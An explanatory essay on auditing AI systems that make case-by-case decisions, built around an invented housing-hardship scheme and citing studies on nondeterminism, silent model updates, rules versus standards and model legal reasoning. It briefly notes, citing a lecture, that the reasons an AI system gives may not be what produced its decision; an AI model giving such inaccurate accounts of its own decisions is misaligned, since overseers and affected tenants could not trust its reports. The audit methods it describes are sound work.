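# Auditing AI systems that decide case by case and are hard to predict

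## What makes a decision system hard to predict, and what an audit is for

Public bodies and companies increasingly use AI systems, most of them built on large language models, to make or prepare decisions about individual people. Some of these systems apply rules, which fix the decision once a few facts are known. Others are context-sensitive decision systems, whose decisions depend on the way many features of a case combine, so no short list of rules can reproduce them. Auditing such a system means examining it systematically against stated criteria and reporting the result to someone who can act on it. This differs from checking a set of rules because nobody can tell in advance what the system will decide.

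An invented housing department receives 40,000 hardship requests a year from tenants who have fallen behind on their rent. Each file contains figures, mainly the tenant's income and arrears, and a letter from the tenant explaining what went wrong. A language model processes the file and then grants a one-off payment that clears the arrears, refuses the payment, or refers the file to an officer. The department created the payment for people who have had a setback and can afford the rent again afterwards.

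Mrs Dunn and Mr Pratt each had an income of £1,150 last month, pay £700 a month in rent, and owe £1,400. Mrs Dunn writes that she missed two months' rent while on sick pay after an operation and went back to full wages on Monday. Mr Pratt writes that his partner has moved out, taking the second wage with her. A grant is the right decision for Mrs Dunn because it would solve her problem. It would help Mr Pratt for only about two months, since rent now takes about 60% of his income. The right decision for him is a referral to an officer who can look for a cheaper flat or a benefit he has not claimed. The difference between the two cases appears only in their letters.

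Some real systems are similar. Jessel, in *The London borough using AI to solve temporary accommodation allocations*, describes a prototype at Newham Council that uses a language model to pick the 20 households that best suit a vacant property, with officers reviewing every match. The council's head of AI puts its accuracy in trials at 89.2%, compared with less than 60% for officers working from spreadsheets, though both figures depend on what the council counts as a right match. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a campaign organisation's investigation from October 2026, found that the UK Home Office uses two generative tools in every asylum decision, one to summarise the case and one to search policy. Specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. A tool that only summarises can still affect the decision, since Mrs Dunn could lose the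 payment if a summary of her letter left out her return to work.

### Why the decision resists prediction

Features interact, so a fact can have no fixed weight. A new job counts in favour of a payment if the arrears come from a gap between jobs, but against it if the job is in another city and the tenant is about to give up the flat. Letters hold many more than 20 facts, but even 20 yes-or-no facts would allow 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible files, which is about 26 years of requests at the department's rate.

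Rules that interact cause trouble even when they are written down. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gave language models eligibility rules with nested exceptions, such as a requirement that applies unless B holds, unless C overrides B. On a simpler set of 43 cases with several alternative routes to eligibility, the leading models made no mistakes. On an invented statute for certifying spacecraft, Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 cases wrong in March 2026, and when Simpson and colleagues ran each of those seven another ten times, it got every run wrong. They sell a rule engine that competes with such models, which is a reason for caution about the comparison. Still, the repeated runs show that a system can give the same answer every time and surprise the people who rely on it.

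Other systems can give different answers to the same input. The department might submit Mr Pratt's file on Monday and get a referral, then submit it unchanged on Tuesday and get a refusal. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens. For each one, it computes a probability for every candidate, and the software then usually draws one at random. Operators can turn off the random draw by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token, but the outputs of commercial services still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> as 0 but 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) as 0.1. A server handles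 many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers, so the result for Mr Pratt's file depends very slightly on how busy the server is.

A difference this small usually has no effect. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several models and types of hardware and found that the variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between about 0.2 and 0.8, so close decisions are the most likely to change.

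How much this matters in practice seems to depend heavily on the model and the task. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had two small open models rank real households in St. Louis by their need for housing, and ran each model twice on the same data. The correlation between each model's two rankings was between 0.03 and 0.48, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Each run compared only about 40% of the possible pairs of households, so some of the disagreement may come from the runs comparing different pairs. Larger models look much steadier on exam questions. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), frontier models gave the same answer all five times on 92–97% of the questions in an American law-school admission test. But examiners write such questions to have one right answer, so this consistency may not carry over to cases such as tenants'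 letters.

A system's behaviour can also change after it has been tested. Suppose the department tests its system in January and is satisfied. In March the company behind the model replaces it under the same name, and letters like Mrs Dunn's start to produce referrals, although nobody at the department has changed anything. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, report that the name "deepseek-chat" stayed in service for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten releases. In the tests by Simpson and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 89.7% to 98.5% correct on the spacecraft cases between March and April 2026, again with no change of name. This was an improvement, but it made the March figure wrong for anyone still relying on it.

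Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, searched systematically for such changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent a one-letter prompt to 189 model services and recorded the probabilities of the first token returned. They detected 37 suspected changes across seven of the ten providers, and none at OpenAI. No provider confirmed a particular change, and two of those they contacted replied that they could not share details.

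Finally, the same model behaves differently depending on how it is set up. The provider builds or supplies the system, and the deployer uses it to decide about people. Two housing departments could rent the same model from the same provider and still reach different decisions on Mr Pratt, because one has instructed the model to refer any tenant whose income has recently fallen and the other has instructed it to refer only tenants with a document missing. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the settings that shape a model's behaviour: the prompts, the decoding settings (including temperature), the documents and tools the model can draw on, and any safety filters around it.

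The deployer does not choose all of these knowingly. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own service, offering the same model, does not. Such a filter could conceivably block a letter about domestic violence before the model processed any of it. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) therefore separates the audit of a model from the audit of a deployed system. A provider's published test results cover the model, not the whole system that the department's tenants deal with.

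### Unpredictable and opaque are different things

Opening the "black box" would not by itself make a system predictable. A system is opaque if people cannot see how it reaches its decisions, and unpredictable if they cannot tell what it will decide until they run it. Suppose the department downloads an open model, runs it on its own machines, freezes the version and fixes the order of every addition. Its engineers can now inspect every number in the model and replay any calculation exactly, but they still have to submit tomorrow's letter to find out what the model will do with it. *Position Paper* (2019), an essay on transparent machine learning, also holds that whether people can understand a program's output does not depend on whether they could have predicted it.

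A system can also be opaque but quite predictable. If a vendor keeps a simple scoring formula secret, an auditor who submits a few hundred trial files may soon be able to forecast nearly every score. Access to a system's internals is therefore useful, but it does not replace testing the system. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, accordingly define auditability as a system's capacity to undergo independent evaluation, whether or not it is transparent or explainable.

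An auditor's job is far easier when the scoring formula is published. The St. Louis households had answered a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which more than a thousand North American communities have used to rank homeless people for help. The version for single adults has 35 questions, and a fixed rubric turns the answers into a score. An auditor who has the rubric can calculate any household's score by hand, see which answers count and by how much, and confirm that the same answers always produce the same score.

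Reading the rubric is enough to tell what the formula will output for a given file, but it leaves other questions open. Critics say the questionnaire is biased against some groups and oversimplifies complicated needs, and only evidence about the people themselves can settle that. The rubric also doesn't show what caseworkers do with the score. In the data that Pokharel and colleagues examined, the score somewhat predicted which single adults received intensive housing help, but it had almost no predictive power for families and young people.

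A formula built on the hardship department's figures would treat Mrs Dunn and Mr Pratt alike, and anyone could foresee that error. In choosing whether to accept it for the sake of predictability, the department is choosing where to allow judgement. Once the department has chosen a context-sensitive system, the auditor can learn very little about how it will decide from reading its instructions, and has to submit cases and study the decisions.

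### What an audit has to answer

Definitions of an audit vary mainly in how much independence they require. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes a recent book that calls an audit a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. Verma and colleagues require that it also be independent. Diakopoulos suggests calling a product team's examination of its own work "evaluation" or "assurance" instead. All these definitions presuppose a criterion, fixed beforehand, against which the auditor tests the decisions. Without one, an examiner can describe what the system does but has no basis for calling any of it wrong.

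Auditors also differ from reviewers, who check individual decisions and can change them. If the system refuses Mr Pratt, a reviewer can correct the decision, while an auditor wants to know how many similar cases were also refused.

For the hardship system, the auditor has four questions to answer:

1. How often does the system fail?
2. For whom does it fail?
3. Can the department reconstruct a single decision?
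4. Who answers for the outcome?

A failure is a decision that no competent person could defend for that case, or one that breaks a fixed rule. Suppose the system fails on 2% of requests, which is 800 tenants a year. That average may hide large differences between groups. If 4,000 of the requests come from people writing in a second language, and half of the failures fall on them, their failure rate is 10%, while everyone else's is about 1.1%.

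Comparing groups does not fully show who bears the failures. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, argue that consistent treatment is part of fair procedure. A person whose priority depends on arbitrary features of the process has a complaint even if every group does equally well on average. The complaint is more serious when a single system decides at scale, because a quirk in the department's model can affect anyone who applies, whereas an officer's bad afternoon affects a handful of tenants.

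Reconstructing a decision matters because people appeal months later. If Mr Pratt receives a refusal in March and challenges it in June, running his file again will show only what the system does in June. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine providers and found none that lets outsiders verify that it serves the model described in its published evaluations. The department will have to rely largely on the records it stored in March.

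The provider may have changed the model, the department wrote the instructions, and an officer may have let the refusal stand, so each can blame the other two for the harm. An auditor cannot determine by testing who is responsible, but can find out whether anyone had decided this before the harm occurred.

Even good answers to all four questions only provide information. Diakopoulos stresses that audits do not guarantee accountability, and that other people have to understand the findings and use them. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software for interpreting DNA evidence, treats the audit as one part of a longer process in which the audited organisation faces consequences or has to act on the result. If that process is missing or the audit is poor, the result may be "audit washing", in which a bad system gains credibility just from having been audited. The study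 cites research on New York City's law on automated hiring tools, under which an audit can meet the legal requirements without fully assessing bias. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) gives an example of stronger enforcement, in which the UK Information Commissioner's Office, a regulator that can impose penalties, fined TikTok for misusing children's data.

In the housing department, much therefore depends on who receives the report. A head of service who learns that the system fails one in ten tenants writing in a second language can suspend automatic refusals for that group, have officers reopen past ones and get the instructions rewritten. The team that bought the software may not be able to do any of this. The recipient also needs the authority to order another audit because, as *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) argues, the evidence expires whenever the provider changes the model. When a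 provider announces that it will retire a model version, the notice usually goes to the IT staff, and somebody has to make sure the auditor gets it too.

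## Deciding which decisions to leave to judgement and which to fix by rule

Before the housing department can plan an audit, it has to decide how much of the hardship decision to leave to judgement, that is, to weighing all the details of a case without a formula fixed beforehand. The parts it fixes by rule are easy to check. For example, if a payment must equal the arrears on the rent account, a short program can compare the two figures in every file overnight. Checking whether Mr Pratt's trouble is temporary requires somebody who knows the work to read his letter, and two such people may disagree.

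### What rules and standards cost

Legal scholars have studied a similar choice for decades. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, a broad norm that a judge applies to the facts after the event. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the effort each requires. A rule usually takes more effort to create, because lawmakers have to work out the answers in advance. A standard takes more effort to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the official who later judges what they did.

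Whether a rule or judgement is the better choice depends on how often the situation arises. Suppose the department would spend £9,000 on writing and checking a rule for tenants who have lost a second earner. Judging such a case from scratch costs £6 in officer time, and applying the rule would cost £1. The rule saves £5 a case, so it pays for itself after 1,800 cases. That takes one year if there are 1,800 such tenants a year, and nine years if there are 200.

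Rules and standards also place the burden on different people. The department pays to write a rule, which a tenant can then read to know whether to wait for the payment or borrow from a relative. Under a standard, the tenant has to guess. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can easily find out how it applies to them.

A language model can apply a standard to a letter for pennies, which removes most of the £5 saving and with it the usual reason for writing a rule. But the tenant still has to guess, and the department now has to pay people to check whether the model judged well. The model also works out what the standard means each time it decides, so what counts as "temporary hardship" may shift when the provider replaces the model, whereas a rule in the department's own software stays the same.

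Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed the law should be, so a rule can be complicated. If the department refused everyone whose rent exceeded half of last month's income, it would refuse both Mrs Dunn and Mr Pratt, who each spend 61% of that income on rent. A rule based on next month's income would distinguish between them. If Mrs Dunn's full wage is £1,900, her rent will take 37% of it. The department could find out next month's income without judgement, by adding a question to the form and asking for a letter from the employer.

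Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, expected technology to remove the need to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would translate it into a simple command for every possible situation. Each command, which Casey and Niblett call a micro-directive, would be as clear as a rule to the person who receives it and as closely fitted to the circumstances as a standard. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* predicts a less drastic change, in which computing produces "computable standards and dynamic rules".

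The hardship system is not a micro-directive because tenants learn the answer only after they apply. The department could let them test a draft letter first and see the likely result. That would give them the predictability of a rule, but some would reword the letter until the system granted the payment. Even with a complete catalogue listing the command for every case, an auditor would still need to check whether the commands served the goal, and nobody could read a million entries to find out.

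### One provider's choice

Anthropic faced the same decision about its own models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, version of 21 January 2026) sets out the values and behaviour towards which the company trains its Claude models. It generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. The document explains that judgement can adapt to situations nobody foresaw, but with some loss of predictability, transparency and "evaluability", which is roughly how easily someone can tell whether the model behaved well. Clear rules make violations easier to spot and the model harder to manipulate, but they can lead to poor outcomes where following them no longer serves their goal.

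Askell and colleagues think rules make most sense when errors are severe enough that predictability becomes critical, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. They therefore keep a small number of hard constraints, which Claude should respect even if someone has convinced it that ethics requires otherwise.

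They favour judgement partly because they worry that a model trained to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this does the person no good, might come to put protecting itself from blame ahead of helping. This gives providers a reason to be careful with narrow rules in training. It matters little to a housing department, which writes instructions for a finished model and can enforce its rules in separate software.

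An auditor can use the constitution to see what kind of behaviour Anthropic was aiming for. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's actual behaviour may differ, and they expect to revise the document in important ways.

### Whether good judgement follows principles

Some philosophers think that no set of rules, however long, could capture good judgement. Jonathan Dancy, who defends moral particularism in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), holds that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. Giving someone pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse. Dancy finds the same pattern outside ethics. If an object looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and vice versa, it is a reason to believe the object is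 blue.

John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that moral competence cannot be codified, and that however carefully someone writes the rules, applying them mechanically will sometimes strike a decent person as wrong. On this view, a good housing officer has a trained ability to notice what matters in a letter, and a manual can describe only part of that ability.

An audit is still possible on either view, since both allow that a particular decision can be right or wrong. But the auditor would have to get the criterion from competent people judging actual cases, because no document could contain all of it. Conclusions would also carry over less well from one case to another. Suppose the auditor submits two versions of a file that differ only in whether the tenant has a new job, and the job turns a refusal into a grant. If Dancy is right, a new job may properly turn a grant into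 a refusal in the next file. The auditor would therefore need to test many cases like the ones the department receives, and could say little about unusual ones.

Critics reply that there can still be a principle when a feature counts for a decision in one case and against it in another. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge point out that principles can include conditions. "A new job counts in favour of a payment unless the tenant will have to give up the flat" covers both cases. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue from how people learn. A child hears the word "unfair" applied to a limited number of cases and then applies it to new ones, so the cases must share some pattern that somebody could in principle state. A language model seems an even clearer example, since its behaviour follows from a finite set of numbers. But there are billions of these numbers, so a rule written in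 terms of them would not help an auditor who wanted a checklist.

Brad Hooker objects on more practical grounds that if people decided without principles, others could not predict what they would do and would have little reason to trust them. Dancy answers that people often predict one another well without knowing of any principles the other person follows. That seems true of colleagues who have worked together for years. A newly installed model has no such history with the department, and an audit is one way to build that history.

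Marcello Guarini tested some of these ideas on small neural networks, starting with a 2006 paper. He trained a network on short descriptions of killing and of allowing someone to die, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable, without giving it any principles. It then classified most new cases sensibly. Guarini argued that people could still describe its behaviour with principles that do not settle every case, such as that killing counts against an act. His networks handled only a few simple features, so the result shows only that a system can learn from cases and still behave in a way that principles describe.

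If something similar holds for the hardship system, an auditor can check more than individual verdicts. Officers might agree that returning to full wages in the same job always counts in favour of a grant. The auditor could add that fact to 200 files and look for any decisions that changed from grant to refusal. The auditor would need to explain each change, which might come from a fault in the system or an exception the officers had overlooked.

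### Whether models weigh circumstances when a rule applies

A department that leaves decisions to a model's judgement also has to check that the model exercises judgement. If the model treats every guideline as a strict rule, its decisions will have the errors that strict rules cause, but nobody will be able to read the rules it is applying.

Experiments with judges give some reason to worry about this. Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war-crimes case, based on a real one from an international tribunal. Different judges received different versions of the file, which varied in which outcome precedent supported and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The judges responded to sympathy and not to precedent. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with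 OpenAI's GPT-4o. It responded to precedent and not to sympathy, much as law students had, and changing the prompt did not make it act more like a judge.

The second experiment had a clearer right answer. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, asked 61 federal judges which state's law should govern a lawsuit over a car accident. Half the versions of the case placed the court in Wyoming, whose rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, and half placed it in South Dakota, whose standard is to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. According to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, the experimenters took this to mean the state where both parties lived. They also varied which side seemed more sympathetic.

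Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions or that the rule constrained them more than the standard did. Spamann and Klerman (2023) add, in a summary of the experiment, that judges who should have used the standard tended to follow the older rule about the place of the accident.

Posner and Saran then gave the case to GPT-5 and published the results as *Silicon Formalism*. According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech trade-press report, GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, o4-mini 79%, Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 50% each. A department therefore cannot assume that one model will follow a rule because another does.

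Posner and Saran do not treat the judges' departures from the law simply as mistakes. A standard leaves room for discretion, which a judge may use to avoid a result that seems unjust. In an April 2026 lecture, covered in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner noted that students also apply the law rigidly and asked whether anyone would want them as judges.

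These results are weaker evidence about hardship decisions than they may appear. In both experiments the sympathetic details were legally irrelevant, so a model that ignored them was doing what the law required. Mrs Dunn's return to work, however, is highly relevant. To test whether a model can weigh such facts, an experimenter has to vary a fact that should affect the decision.

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) separates a rule's text from its purpose. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs so that noisy pets will not disturb the customers. A blind man who brings in a quiet guide dog breaks the rule's text but not its purpose, while a customer with a badly behaved monkey does the reverse. People and models rated how far they agreed that each character had broken the rule.

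Both the text and the purpose of a rule affected the answers of all 13 models, including in stories written after the first four models had finished training. The text usually mattered more. In a test of four smaller models on a seven-point scale, breaking the text had an estimated effect of 1.75 to 2.72, while defeating the purpose had an estimated effect of 0.8 to 1.19. Their average ratings also correlated closely with those of 115 human participants, with a median of about 0.91. These models evidently take account of circumstances even when a rule is clear.

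Models differ a great deal in how much weight they give to a rule's purpose. When a character had broken a rule's text but not its purpose, and the prompt included a reminder to reflect for 15 seconds, Claude 3 Opus classed this as a violation 98% of the time and Gemini Pro 1.5 did so 70% of the time. Gemini's figure fell to 54% when the reminder was that only four seconds were available, although neither reminder changed how long the model had. Both models are now old, so the gap between them matters more than the exact figures.

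Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries. The circumstances of such cases can legitimately change the outcome. For each case, lawyers wrote up the court's actual judgment and two flawed alternatives. One applied the statute regardless of the circumstances, and the other relied on grounds that had no legal support. A program then measured which of the three a model's own decision most resembled in outcome and sentence.

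In the 128 evaluation cases, GPT-5.6's answer was nearer to the court's judgment than to the rigid or unsupported one 94% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 84%. Of the four commercial models' 53 misses, 39 were on the rigid side. Three smaller or open models mostly erred the other way. Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, was nearest the court's judgment in 55% of cases, the unsupported one in 30% and the rigid one in 15%. The evidence about individual commercial models is thin, since GPT-5.6 missed only eight cases. The scoring also assumes that the court was right.

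How a deployer sets up a model can change which errors it tends to make. When Tu and colleagues made Qwen reason in strict legal steps, from the statute to the facts to the conclusion, its unsupported judgments fell from 30% to 14%, but its rigid ones rose from 15% to 18%. In their own system, removing the stored lessons about how courts had treated similar circumstances shifted the errors back towards the statute's default. A housing department that told its model to apply the policy strictly might likewise get fewer invented reasons and more refusals like the one Mr Pratt could receive. Giving the model examples of how experienced officers had decided difficult cases might have the opposite effect.

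### Dividing the hardship decision

The three circumstances in which Askell and colleagues favour rules give the department a reasonable starting point. It fixes five matters:

1. Refuse anyone who is not a tenant of the department or who owes no rent.
2. Pay exactly the arrears shown on the rent account, whatever figure the letter gives.
3. Never refuse a request while a required document is missing, unless the department has asked for it and waited 14 days.
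4. Refer any tenant with a date for an eviction hearing to an officer.
5. Never grant a payment because of a return to work without a payslip or an employer's letter.

The third and fourth rules guard against severe errors, since a tenant could lose a home over a missing bank statement. The fifth guards against manipulation. Once tenants learn that the system favours people who have gone back to work, some will falsely write that they have.

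The third rule, as the department worded it, depends only on things a program can look up: whether the document is there, whether a request went out, and when. A more natural wording, "never refuse because of a missing document", would require the auditor to know why the system refused. Posner warned in his lecture that the reasons an AI system gives may not be what produced its decision.

The department should also enforce these rules in ordinary software around the model, because the model may not follow them correctly when they are only in its instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the full text of the spacecraft statute and still misapplied it. If the model refuses a tenant whose bank statement is missing, the software can block the refusal and send a letter asking for the statement.

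Rules have drawbacks too. If Mrs Dunn had an eviction hearing on Friday, the fourth rule would send her to an officer even though a grant would solve her problem at once. The department accepts the delay because a wrong refusal at that stage could leave someone without a home.

The model still decides the questions that depend on a tenant's full circumstances: whether the setback is over, whether the tenant can afford the rent from now on, and whether a payment would solve the problem or only postpone it. It also decides which of the remaining tenants need an officer. Since models respond to a rule's purpose as well as its text, the instructions should state what the payment is for.

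Suppose that 2,500 requests a year come from people who are not tenants or owe nothing, and another 1,500 from tenants with a hearing date. The rules then settle these 4,000 requests and leave the other 36,000 to the model's judgement, though they still limit what it can do. Software can check every case for compliance with the rules. If checking one judgement takes three officers 20 minutes each, checking all 36,000 would take 36,000 hours, or about 22 people working for a year, so the auditor will have to rely on a sample of the judgements.

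Before paying for that, the department can check whether the model is exercising judgement at all. It might collect 50 pairs of files like Mrs Dunn's and Mr Pratt's, in which the figures are the same but officers think the letters call for different decisions. If the model gives both tenants the same answer in 40 of the pairs, it is mostly deciding on the figures. The department could then improve the instructions, try another model, or write the formula down and publish it.

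## Setting what counts as a wrong decision, and who audits

For the 4,000 requests that the rules settle, software can check the decisions against the rules, but the other 36,000 have no correct answers on file. When a tenant's work hours may or may not recover, nobody can look up whether the department should grant the payment or refer her to an officer. The auditor needs another criterion for these requests, and the department has to agree to it before testing starts, because afterwards people can explain away almost any result.

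The head of service cannot safely approve the model's instructions and then treat whatever follows from them as correct. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a program they helped to build that shows why. It controlled a smart home and followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that permits a bad consequence as a side effect of a good act but never as the means to it. In their example, the home is on fire at night. The designers had given the occupants' safety a value of 10 and the use of the lights a value of −1, because the lights use electricity. People needed the lights to find their way out, so the program treated using them as a bad means to a good end and ruled out the evacuation. Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved the design without noticing the problem.

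### Asking a panel for the acceptable range

The most direct criterion is the acceptable range, the set of decisions that competent people could defend for a given case. To find it, the auditor gives the same file to several experienced officers, who each decide the case alone because the first opinion voiced in a meeting tends to influence the others.

Suppose one file comes from Ms Reed, a care assistant who writes in June that her employer cut her hours in March. She earned £1,300 last month, pays £700 in rent and owes £2,100. A letter from her employer, at the back of the file, says that she will return to full hours in September, on £2,000 a month. Five officers decide as follows:

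| Officer | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | Grant | Her full wage will cover the rent from September |
| B | Refer | She will fall further behind before September |
| C | Grant | The employer's letter is definite |
| D | Refer | She may qualify for a benefit until then |
| E | Refuse | Nothing shows that her income will recover |

The auditor then shows the whole panel everyone's reasons and asks, for each possible decision, whether a competent officer could defend it. Officer E had missed the employer's letter and withdraws the refusal. All five would defend a grant or a referral, and none would defend a refusal. The acceptable range for Ms Reed is therefore a grant or a referral, and the system fails if it refuses her.

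If the auditor had counted the original votes, the range would have included the decision Officer E reached through an oversight. Votes can also leave out a good decision. If one in five competent officers would choose it, there is about a 33% chance (0.8<sup>5</sup>) that nobody on a panel of five does. The auditor therefore asks about all three decisions, including any that no officer chose.

The department also needs a rule for files on which the panel still disagrees about whether a decision is defensible. It might require three of the five members to defend the decision. Suppose that exactly two members defend the system's decision in 12 of 300 files. Those files count as failures under a three-vote rule but not under a two-vote rule, so the choice of rule changes the failure rate by four percentage points. The auditor should report the failure rate under both rules.

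### Measuring how far people disagree

Five officers form ten pairs. On Ms Reed's file only two pairs agreed, A with C and B with D, so 80% of the pairs disagreed. Averaging this percentage over all the files gives the panel's overall rate of disagreement.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this kind of exercise a noise audit in their book *Noise* (2021). Several professionals judge identical cases independently, and the auditor measures the spread, which requires no knowledge of the right answers. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports on one that two of the three ran at an insurance company. The median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing the same policy and 43% between adjusters valuing the same claim, while the median guess of 828 senior executives had been 10%. If two quotes average £10,000, a 55% difference means that one customer would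 pay £7,250 and another £12,750. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book, cites a study of judges in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half.

It helps to know where the disagreement comes from. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book's ideas to cancer treatment, separates level noise, where one person is consistently stricter than another, from pattern noise, where people respond differently to particular kinds of case. They combine as squares:

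system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Suppose officers score the strength of each request from 0 to 100, and the audit finds level noise of 6 points and pattern noise of 8. The system noise is 10 points, because the squares add up (6² + 8² = 10²). The department could reduce the level noise by telling strict officers how their refusal rates compare with their colleagues'. According to Econlib, the book describes pattern noise as the largest source of noise in many systems. It is harder to remove, because one officer may be generous to people on irregular contracts and another to people with children, and they would have to discuss such cases to discover the difference.

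Disagreement among officers limits what the department can demand of the system. Suppose 60% of competent officers would grant the payment to tenants like Ms Reed and 40% would refer them. Two officers picked at random would agree on such a file 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A system that always grants would agree with a random officer 60% of the time, which is the highest rate possible. No system could meet a contract requiring 95% agreement with officers on these files, but the department can still require every decision to fall within the acceptable range.

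The department can also find out how often its own staff fail. The auditor could mix officers' past decisions with the system's and hide from the panel which are which. If the panel places 6% of the officers' decisions and 3% of the system's outside the range, requiring no failures would hold the system to a standard the officers don't meet. Knowing this, the department might still require no failures among refusals.

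A panel with little noise can still be wrong, since officers who all make the same mistake agree perfectly. Experts can also make decisions that do not match their own assessments. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) found no statistically significant relationship between experts' ratings of how well people functioned and their decisions on whether to grant those people disability benefits. Psychologists were also more likely than physicians to classify people as needing support, while language models decided much as physicians did. Housing officers might similarly set a different range from debt advisers, so the department should include both on the panel.

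### Whether models can replace the panel

If five officers each spend 20 minutes on every file, 300 files take 500 hours of their combined time. Several language models could decide the same files in minutes, and there is some evidence that models judge as people do.

Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, compared people with models in more than 10,000 simulated judgements about negligence, contracts and consent. Each model session received one version of a story, in which, for example, a safety precaution was either common practice or rare. Like the human participants, some models gave social norms more weight than economic efficiency when judging carelessness. But the models often weighted the factors differently than people did, which could matter a great deal in a close case.

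A more serious problem for an auditor is that models' answers vary too little. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that people disagreed far more than models did on legal questions, even across different model families, settings and prompts. Suppose competent officers split 60 to 40 between granting and referring, and five models all grant. The models have predicted the majority correctly, but an auditor who used them to set the range of acceptable decisions would count every referral as a failure.

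A letter's writing style can also affect a model's judgment. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added informal wording and other surface changes to texts that models were judging, with random sampling turned off for the locally run models. With a realistic amount of informal wording, a Llama model changed its choice about 12% of the time and a GPT model about 2%. Newer and larger models tended to be steadier. Many tenants write informally, though, and a panel whose judgments change with writing style cannot fairly judge a system that may have the same fault.

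Models could still reduce the work. The auditor might ask officers to look first at files where several models disagree with the system. Officers would also need to decide a sample of the files where the models and the system agree, because models trained on similar text may all make the same mistakes.

### Using decided cases as precedents

Once the panel has decided Ms Reed's file, the department can store it as a precedent, a decided case with its reasons. The entry might record that refusal is unacceptable because her employer has confirmed a return to full hours within three months and her full wage will cover the rent. Later, a warehouse worker with smaller arrears sends a letter confirming his full hours from next month. His case is at least as strong on every reason the panel gave. If the system refuses him, the auditor can count this as a failure without reconvening the panel, unless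 somebody can point to a difference that justifies the refusal.

Tenants and their advisers can also use precedents to argue that a case resembles one the department accepted. They would find it difficult to argue from a range that exists only in the auditor's files.

But two cases never match completely. If the warehouse worker has £3,000 in savings and Ms Reed had none, somebody has to decide whether the savings matter, because her precedent doesn't settle it. Dancy would add that a fact that helped her might count against somebody else. The auditor can therefore rely on precedents for cases close to those already decided, but needs the panel for unusual ones.

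Precedents can also preserve old mistakes. If officers spent years wrongly refusing people on irregular contracts, an auditor who used their decisions as the standard would count those refusals as correct and pass a system that copied them. To guard against this, the auditor can have a new panel decide some of the old cases without seeing the original decisions.

### Checking relations between decisions

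An auditor can also find errors by comparing two decisions, without knowing the right answer to either. The comparison needs a rule for how the decisions should relate, which software testers call a metamorphic relation. For hardship payments, an obvious rule is that worse hardship must never lower the chance of relief. The auditor could copy Ms Reed's file, add a disabled child whom she supports, and submit both versions. If the system refers the original and refuses the version with the child, at least one of the decisions is wrong.

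Testing relations between decisions can expose faults that checking each decision against an acceptable range would miss. The panel accepts either a grant or a referral for Ms Reed, so the system could grant payments to tenants who write fluently and refer similar tenants who do not, while staying within the range. Auditors would detect this by testing whether the decision stays the same, as it should, when a letter is rewritten in plainer English.

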